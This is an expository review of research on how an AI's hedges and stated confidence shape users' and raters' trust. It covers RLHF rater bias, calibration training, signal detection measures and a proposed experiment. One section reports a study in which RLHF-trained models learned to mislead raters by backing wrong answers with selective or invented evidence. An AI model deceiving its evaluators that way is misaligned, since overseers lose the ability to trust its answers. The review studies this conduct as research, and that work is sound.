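In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues gave users explanations to read as well. In two main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions came from the same multiple-choice exam or from a trivia collection, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

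In the first experiment, people read the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated how often the answers were right. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one a higher probability about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

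The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and its stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). The shortest version gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words, while the longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People's estimates rose clearly with each step in certainty. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but didn't help them pick out the right answers. On the same measure, people scored 54 per cent with the longest explanations and 57 per cent with the shortest.

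The length of the explanations seems to have worked as a cue, much as the number of arguments did for students with little at stake in Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment, which Steyvers and colleagues cite. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to evaluate the explanations, so their ability to elaborate was low however hard they tried.

The role of certainty is harder to identify. The researchers produced the doubtful explanations by instructing the model to mention that it wasn't sure, and the model often added reasons for doubt. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the long doubtful explanation included the mistaken objection that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. Part of the apparent effect of certainty may therefore come from worse arguments in the doubtful explanations. The shortest version avoids this problem, but it contains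 no reasons that people could scrutinise or whose interpretation certainty could bias. Participants were estimating a probability, so they may well have weighed "I am not sure" as evidence, and the design makes it impossible to tell whether they did that or used the phrase as a shortcut.

To estimate what accurate wording would do, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, but these were no more accurate when the wording matched. Participants went along with the AI 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the AI was right on 39 per cent of the same questions, so learning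 that an answer was doubtful was little help to participants who had no better one.

### Whether hedging improves accuracy

Users who can look things up may gain more from a hedge. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, found that first-person hedges made users more accurate. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise the same experiment as finding that hedges lowered acceptance of AI answers without improving accuracy, which contradicts the accuracy result.

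Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw no hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

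| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges reliably reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, which could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

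The mistaken summary may come from a different comparison. Within the first-person group, people were right about 74 per cent of the time after unhedged answers and 76 per cent after hedged ones, which is not a reliable difference. Hedges in this experiment were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong, so people couldn't have used them to decide which answers to reject. Instead, people seem to have benefited from being more cautious about all the answers. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. These differences come from exploratory analyses, and Kim and colleagues didn't test them.

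If a hedge leads people to scrutinise an answer, it should lower agreement with wrong answers but not with right ones. A first-person hedge lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and with right ones by only 3 or 4, which fits this prediction slightly. But people agreed with over 90 per cent of the right answers that had no hedge, and percentage-point drops are hard to compare when one starts so close to 100. The hedge cut the odds of agreement by roughly a third in both cases, as a cue or an argument would.

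Other measures give better evidence that hedges made people check the AI's answers. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of unhedged ones. People in the impersonal group spent 2.23 minutes on questions with hedged answers and 1.84 minutes on the rest. These results support the amount-of-thinking role, although much of the extra effort went into finding other sources rather than examining the AI's explanation.

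Oba and Berger found that people's hedges persuade better in the first person, whereas here the first-person hedges seemed to persuade less. Both findings can be true if "I" strengthens whatever the speaker expresses, because most of Oba and Berger's hedges expressed some confidence and these expressed doubt. But the evidence that first-person hedges persuade less is weaker than it looks, because within each group, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement from 85 to 71 per cent, and a first-person one only from 80 to 73 per cent. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, presents first-person hedges as a way to reduce overreliance, citing this study. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them on actual users.

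### How much a model's hedge is worth

A study that adds hedges at random can't show what well-placed hedges would do. Poelitz and colleagues tested well-placed hedges with 210 people, who judged recordings of a person instructing an AI to place puzzle pieces. In most versions, participants couldn't see the board. They read the AI's message and decided whether to accept its move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece about 36 per cent of the time.

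The researchers varied the message but kept the moves the same. In one version, they used their knowledge of the right pieces to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, they added hedges wherever the model reported high uncertainty.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
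| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The description helped, and adding accurately placed hedges helped further, about as much as seeing the board did. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did not reliably improve on the description alone.

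It is unclear which role the accurately placed hedges played, because every hedged move was wrong. People might have rejected the move because of the hedge itself, or because the hedge led them to compare the description with the instruction. The other hedges are more informative because 13 of the 42 fell on right moves. Acceptance of those moves dropped from 87 to 49 per cent, while acceptance of the hedged wrong moves dropped from 57 to 41 per cent. Closer scrutiny should have kept people from rejecting the right moves, so they probably used the hedge as a shortcut or as evidence against the move. However, this conclusion is based on only 13 moves, and participants had little reason to look closely because their choices had no consequences.

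Models' ordinary hedges are also weak evidence of whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 25 per cent of models' wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. Its figures imply that about 44 per cent of answers were wrong overall, compared with 40 per cent of those without a hedge, so a user who sees no hedge should become only slightly more confident. A hedge is more informative, since 64 per cent of hedged answers were wrong, but most wrong answers don't contain one. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, describe a starker case in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked ChatGPT to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time but hedged only 7.5 per cent of its responses.

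When a model correctly disagrees with a user, tentative wording can fail to convey that the user is wrong. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response to them. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate.

With experience, users might learn to correct for a badly calibrated system. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch moving dots for a second and then read an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and immediately found out. There were actually equal numbers of dots, so over the 50 rounds they could improve only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. Li and Steyvers describe a person's interpretation of that confidence with the equation

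log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. A higher b means the person trusts the AI more at every level of stated confidence, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in that confidence. On average, people began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a stated 50 per cent to mean about 65 per cent and a stated 10 per cent to mean about 29 per cent.

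People given an overconfident AI accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19 per cent in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the signal, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn this. Most people therefore adjusted the weight they gave stated confidence to its track record, as they would with evidence, rather than applying a fixed rule that confidence means accuracy. However, the conditions were unusually good for learning. An ideal observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97 per cent of the time, and feedback was constant, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may never find out whether it was right.

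It may be more useful to show people what to check than how uncertain the system is. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary confidence cues in long answers with a system that picks out doubtful passages, explains the concern and suggests what to do. The 18 participants checked answers more efficiently and directed their effort better with this system. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the elaboration likelihood model, because a confidence cue alone may motivate people to check an answer without making them more able to do so.

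### Raters and assertive answers

The main evidence on raters comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers had several models summarise news, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Instructions hidden from the raters made some answers cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers then judged 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

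Raters missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The raters nevertheless marked more errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the scores. The hidden instructions give better evidence because they changed the tone deliberately. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored worst. But the cautious instructions also raised the refusal rate, from 3.5 per cent among ordinary answers to 24 per cent. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their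 main results on errors, but the remaining cautious answers may still have been less helpful.

Raters' general impressions also seem to affect their judgements of fact. In another part of the study, raters marked more factual errors in answers shown with the wrong question, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the question. Overall quality scores also depended much less on factual errors than on whether the model had refused to answer, which raters can see without the work of checking facts.

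Any of the four roles could explain why raters missed errors in assertive answers. They may have used the tone as a shortcut, weighed it as a sign of knowledge, read doubtful claims more generously because of it, or checked less. To separate these explanations, one experiment would have to vary stated certainty, the quality of the answers and how much effort people put into judging them. None of these studies does so, for raters or users. Poelitz and colleagues come closest, because their participants judged right and wrong moves with and without hedges, but the researchers didn't vary effort.

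Some of the findings about users probably apply to raters too. Both groups find certainty easy to notice and facts hard to check, and both trust confident wording more than they should. The benefits of hedging are less likely to carry over. Users in the medical experiment sometimes responded to a hedge by searching for the answer, which helped them get it right. A rater with a long queue of answers has less reason to search, and may mark the hedge down as unhelpful even if she thinks it is justified. The reliance percentages from the trivia experiments also can't be converted into rating points, because deciding to look up an answer isn't the same as giving it a low score.

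### From ratings to training

Developers use raters' preferences to train models as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted scores. If raters score confident answers higher than their accuracy justifies, the reward model can learn to do the same, and training will push the language model towards confident wording. This can reinforce the effect, because raters will probably miss more errors in the more confident answers.

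There is fairly good evidence that raters favour assertive answers, but much less that training on their ratings makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, with Command 52B, which Cohere had trained further on preference scores by a different method. For answers of the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. But the models also differ in size, maker and training data, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. The team calls the evidence preliminary and suggests that future work use equivalent base models. A clean test would train one copy of a model on ratings that favour certainty and another on ratings that don't, then compare how sure their answers sound at equal accuracy.

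Models could also come to sound sure without any influence from raters. Human feedback is only one hypothesis that Steyvers and colleagues offer. Another is that once a model has produced an answer, it tends to continue with text that makes the answer look likely, so its explanation sounds assertive.

A model trained on ratings may still be able to report its uncertainty when asked. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Tian and colleagues found that such models can state confidence that is better calibrated than their internal probabilities. If so, the training may distort the tone of ordinary answers more than confidence ratings given on request. However, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes work by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent however good their explanations were.

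### Rewarding calibrated statements

Developers can also reward a model for how well its stated certainty matches the facts, using a measure such as the squared-gap score that favoured the cautious financial adviser over the bold one. A model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right, whereas a rater who can't check the answer may prefer a bolder figure.

Researchers have tried several ways to improve how models express certainty, two of which Ulmer and colleagues trace to 2022. Lin and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and fine-tuned them to be better calibrated. Mielke and colleagues used a separate predictor to estimate a model's confidence, then used the estimate to control how sure its wording sounded. Eikema and colleagues (2025) developed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which *Consistent but Miscalibrated* credits with improving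 the calibration of hedges. Liu and colleagues (2026), cited by Poelitz and colleagues, use reinforcement learning to get models to express their uncertainty faithfully. Ulmer and colleagues still found calibration errors of up to 44 per cent in five commercial models.

A model can be well calibrated overall and still attach the same percentage to every answer, so good calibration alone doesn't make stated certainty useful. If a developer also trains on overall ratings, raters' preference for assertive answers may work against the reward for calibration. Hosking and colleagues think quality and assertiveness can be at least partly separated, because Command's answers were less assertive than Llama 2's at the same rated quality. They also suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be careful. Developers would still have to test the wording in each language, because a hedge that makes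 an English reader look something up may not have the same effect in Japanese.

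## Predicting how stated certainty will affect raters of AI answers

Raters miss more factual errors in assertive answers, and the best way to prevent this depends on which role the assertive tone is playing. If raters use it as a shortcut, hiding it should help. If it makes them check less, they may need more time or a reason to keep checking. Someone planning a rating task can predict the role before collecting any ratings:

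1. Record the conditions that affect how much raters can and will think.
2. Use them to place the task on the scale from low to high thinking.
3. Name the role that stated certainty should play at that level.
4. Write down how raters' acceptance of right and wrong answers should change.
5. Test the prediction on answers that experts have already checked.

### Placing a task on the scale

The main conditions to record are how long raters have for each answer, their pay, their expertise, the sources they can consult and how easily the answers can be checked. Pay mostly affects motivation and the others mostly affect ability, so a generous bonus can't make up for missing sources, and averaging the conditions into one score would be a mistake.

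Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe one rating task in enough detail to estimate the raters' motivation and ability to evaluate answers. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage and an AI's argument for one of the answers, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The bonus gave them a reason to think hard, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. The raters were therefore probably motivated but unable to check much beyond what they could settle with a quick search of the passage.

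Investigators should measure how expert raters think they are, as well as what they know. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every financial decision with one that advised on only some. People who considered themselves expert were more accepting of the selective advice, while others tended to be less accepting of it, a difference that would not show in an average. Need for cognition is also worth measuring, because *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people who scored high on it were best at resisting an AI's persuasion.

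An investigator can estimate how checkable the answers are by measuring how closely several raters agree about the same ones. In Hosking and colleagues' study, agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. But raters can also agree on a mistake. The 2025 study *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used deliberately hard questions, and people who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong answers and 67 per cent of the right ones.

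Ordinary attention checks don't measure how closely raters scrutinise an answer. Hosking and colleagues inserted answers to different questions, and raters scored these below the genuine answers over 97 per cent of the time, but the same pool of raters still missed factual errors. The time raters spend reviewing an answer is a more useful measure, though an ambiguous one. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered an AI's clarifying questions reviewed its response for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't. Those who had answered questions may have scrutinised the response less, or the questions may have made it quicker to check.

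Three invented tasks illustrate how the conditions lead to a prediction:

| Rating task | Likely thinking | Expected role of stated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds per answer, flat fee, no sources | Low | Cue |
| Two minutes, flat fee, web search allowed | Moderate | Changes how much raters check |
| Specialists with good sources, no time limit, bonus for accuracy | High | Argument, or bias where the sources don't settle the question |

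The model has no cut-off between these levels. One way to check which level raters are at is to have them judge plainly worded answers under the planned conditions, and have a similar group judge the same answers with ample time and sources. If the first group separates right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the second, its members are probably thinking nearly as hard as they can.

For the moderate task, the investigator must also predict whether certainty will make raters check more or less. In the experiment with weight-guessing advisers, people paid for feedback less often when the adviser was confident, which suggests that raters will check less. Raters who have heard that chatbots can sound confident when they are wrong might check more, so the investigator could first ask a few raters what they infer from a confident answer.

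### Sensitivity and criterion

A rater who accepts 80 per cent of right answers may be a good judge, or she may accept nearly everything. To find out which, we also need to know what share of wrong answers she accepts. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well she separates right answers from wrong ones and a measure of how readily she accepts any answer.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of how likely it is to be right. These impressions tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The rater accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative if she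 accepts answers readily and positive if she is reluctant to.

If H is the share of right answers she accepts and F the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The formulas come from *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) and assume that the impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out.

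Suppose raters judge 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and accept 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. They accept 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so about 18 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. Their sensitivity is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and their criterion is −0.29. The other rows of the table show what might happen if the same answers sounded more certain.

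| Effect of certainty | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 18% |
| Acts as a cue | 89% | 55% | 1.10 | −0.68 | 21% |
| Reduces scrutiny | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 | 22% |
| Increases scrutiny | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | −0.26 | 13% |

When stated certainty acts as a cue, raters accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, so the criterion falls and sensitivity stays practically unchanged. If certainty changes how closely raters scrutinize answers, it mainly affects sensitivity. If it biases careful raters, the criterion should fall mainly for answers that are hard to check, because bias has little effect on how raters judge a claim they can look up. Certainty used as an argument also lowers the criterion, so the criterion alone can't show whether certainty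 acted as an argument or a cue.

Simpler measures would miss much of this. Raters accept about 68 of the 100 answers at baseline and about the same number when scrutiny falls or rises, so average approval would show no effect in either case. Accuracy can be even more misleading. Raters judge 74 answers correctly at baseline and about 76 with the cue, even though they accept more wrong answers with it. Because most of the answers are right, accepting more of them adds more correct judgments than errors.

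There is fairly good evidence that scrutiny affects sensitivity. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), 760 Americans judged whether news headlines were true or false. A six-second limit reduced sensitivity from 1.44 to 1.17 but did not detectably change how readily people called a headline true.

But sensitivity also depends on how easy the errors are to find. Wen and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one version of the passage task, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 65 per cent, while overall approval rose by only 6 percentage points. Raters had probably become less sensitive, although their time and pay were the same. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, which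 made the errors harder to find. To draw conclusions about scrutiny, an investigator therefore has to compare sensitivity on the same answers and vary only the stated certainty.

### When certainty is worth using as evidence

An AI system's certainty, like a witness's, is useful evidence only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a fairly well calibrated system expresses certainty in 60 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Of the 100 answers, 42 right ones and 6 wrong ones then sound certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a certain-sounding answer is right is

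(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.42 / 0.48 = 87.5 per cent

The probability that one of the remaining answers is correct is 28 out of 52, or 54 per cent. If the system were uncalibrated and expressed certainty in 60 per cent of its wrong answers too, both probabilities would stay at 70 per cent. Rathi and colleagues tested two Llama models that were close to this. The models' accuracy hardly varied with how sure they sounded, and 39 per cent of one model's strongly worded answers and 49 per cent of the other's were wrong.

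Suppose raters accept certain-sounding answers at the cue rates in the table, 89 per cent of right answers and 55 per cent of wrong ones, and become stricter with the rest to the same degree, accepting 68 and 26 per cent. With the calibrated system, they accept 81 per cent of right answers and 32 per cent of wrong ones overall, and 14 per cent of the answers they accept are wrong, compared with 18 per cent at baseline. With the uncalibrated system, they accept 43 per cent of wrong answers, and 19 per cent of the answers they accept are wrong.

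The calibrated system raises overall sensitivity from 1.09 to about 1.34 even though nobody has examined an answer more closely. Sensitivity also rose in Li and Steyvers' dot experiment, where people could judge only by the AI's confidence. When that confidence was neither inflated nor deflated, people accepted 72 per cent of right answers and 48 per cent of wrong ones at first, and 90 and 18 per cent after practice, which raised sensitivity from about 0.6 to 2.2. So if certainty is related to correctness in the answers being rated, higher sensitivity doesn't prove closer scrutiny.

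The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues is also easier to interpret in these terms. Their average acceptance rates imply a sensitivity of 0.61 and a criterion of −0.49 when the AI's move was described precisely. Adding hedges only to wrong moves changed these to 0.98 and −0.14, while hedges based on the model's own uncertainty changed them to 0.25 and −0.13. Both kinds of hedge made people more reluctant to accept moves by almost the same amount, but only the hedges on wrong moves helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. The drop in sensitivity with the other hedges could be due to chance.

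### An experiment to separate the roles

To determine which role stated certainty plays, an experiment has to vary the certainty, whether it appears before or after the answer, and the answer's correctness, along with checkability and effort. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) crossed three levels of confidence with two levels of detail, but the AI was always right in its fact-checking task, so that task could not measure sensitivity, meaning how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones.

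In the proposed design, each rater judges 64 answers, half right and half wrong. With a short reference page, raters can check half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, but the page helps little with the rest. The experimenter randomly adds a separate line to each answer, either "I am certain of this answer" or "I am not sure of this answer". The reasons in the answer stay the same, so the arguments are no weaker when the line expresses doubt. Because the line is random, it doesn't indicate whether the answer is right, and any rise in sensitivity must come from something other than using the line as evidence.

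The experiment should have three levels of effort, because one with only hurried and highly motivated raters could miss an effect on scrutiny. Low-effort raters get a flat fee and a time limit slightly below what raters in a pilot needed. Moderate-effort raters get the same fee and a two-minute limit, and high-effort raters get a bonus for accuracy and no time limit. Half of each group see the line about certainty above the answer, and the rest see it only after they finish reading. In every group, the answer disappears before the rater judges it, so nobody can reread it after seeing the line at the end.

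| Role | Where it should appear | Effect of the "certain" line | If raters see it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Low effort | Criterion falls on all answers | Same effect |
| Amount of thinking | Moderate effort | Sensitivity changes, mainly on checkable answers | No effect |
| Bias | High effort | Criterion falls, mainly on hard-to-check answers | Little effect |
| Argument | High effort | Criterion falls, though perhaps less where the reference page settles the matter | Same effect |

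If the late statement of certainty instead makes raters harsher on wrong answers and kinder to right ones, it may have made them more confident in the thoughts they already had. Another test could help show whether raters treat the statement as an argument. The experimenter can truthfully tell some high-effort raters that the statement was chosen at random. Raters who were weighing it as evidence should then ignore it, although others may overcorrect for an influence it never had on them.

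Sultan and colleagues' method suits the analysis. They used a statistical model that estimates sensitivity and readiness to accept together, and allows for differences between people and between headlines. For this experiment, its core would be

z(chance of accepting) = α + βR + γC + δRC

R is +½ for a right answer and −½ for a wrong one, and C is +½ for "certain" and −½ for "not sure". Sensitivity is β, and the criterion is −α. Certainty lowers the criterion by γ and changes sensitivity by δ. The investigator then tests whether γ and δ vary with effort, checkability and timing as she predicted.

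She should first confirm that the effort conditions worked. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, had 634 people in Chile judge headlines about COVID-19, half of them while holding a five-digit number in memory. The load slowed people down and made them worse at recalling the number, but it didn't lead them to accept more false headlines. Perhaps they compensated by taking longer, which a time limit would prevent.

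The sample would have to be large. A strict time limit lowered sensitivity by only about 0.26 in Sultan and colleagues' experiment, and a single line about certainty may well have a smaller effect. If that line lowers sensitivity by 0.2 among moderate-effort raters and not at all among high-effort ones, and acceptance rates are like those in the baseline example, the study would need about 180 raters in each of the six groups, or 1,080 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be somewhat higher because this calculation treats every judgement as independent.

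### Matching remedies to roles

Before choosing a remedy, a developer should measure whether raters accept too many AI answers or too few. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with an AI's help. People who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. This is a criterion of about +0.6, which means they were biased towards rejecting the AI's answer, so making them more suspicious would probably do harm.

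Hiding an answer's stated certainty from raters should counter its effect as a cue or a source of bias, but this is an inference that none of these studies tested on raters. Deleting the hedges may not be enough, because people readily trust plain statements and the answer may sound surer without them. Other features of the presentation can have a similar effect. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the supporting facts in AI answers made people nearly 25 per cent faster at checking the answers and more likely to accept them. If the system is well calibrated, hiding its certainty also removes useful evidence.

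A developer could instead show certainty only after the rater has made a first judgement. The timing experiments suggest that this would prevent bias and any loss of scrutiny, but again nobody has tested it on raters. Berger and colleagues tested a stricter separation, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person settles any disagreement. They simulated this using judgements that people had made without AI advice. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than showing people the advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. However, it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, and did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. It is therefore a poor choice for a developer who employs raters mainly to catch errors.

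Showing a track record should help raters who treat uncalibrated certainty as evidence. Jones and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants that were always right or always wrong. When people got feedback after each conversation, the assistants that were always right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and those that were always wrong 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so people had not worked out for themselves which assistant to trust. Raters rarely get such feedback, but a developer could mix in answers that experts have checked and reveal the verdict after each one. It would be best to show separately how often the system is right when it sounds certain and when it doesn't, because a single overall score could just raise or lower raters' trust in every answer.

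Giving raters more time should weaken the effect of stated certainty when it acts as a cue or reduces scrutiny. Sultan and colleagues' result supports this, as does *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, which found that a time limit left average accuracy ratings about the same but narrowed the gap between ratings of true and false news from 1.09 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. More time is less useful if people spend it consulting another AI. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with sufficient time were generally better at evaluating information, but those with continuous access to a language model scored 34 per cent on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44 per cent for those without one. Extra time also will not help much when raters cannot check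 the answers.

| Remedy | Role it should counter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hide certainty | Cue or bias | Inferred |
| Show certainty after a first judgement | Bias or reduced scrutiny | Inferred from experiments on the timing of source information |
| Collect human and AI judgements separately | Any role, in the first judgement | Simulated from real decisions, with worse results when the AI was wrong |
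| Show a track record | Argument, when certainty is uncalibrated | Tested on people taking an AI's advice |
| Allow more time | Cue or reduced scrutiny | Tested on judgements of news |

Raters could also be trained. In the nearest test, intelligence analysts learned to spot AI-generated images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that their sensitivity rose by 0.36, while their criterion did not change reliably. A developer who tries a remedy on raters should also report both measures. If a warning about overconfident AI lowered acceptance in the baseline example to 68 per cent of right answers and 26 per cent of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall from 18 to 14 per cent. Sensitivity would not change, so the fall would not reflect better judgement. Raters would also reject eight or nine more of the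 70 right answers.
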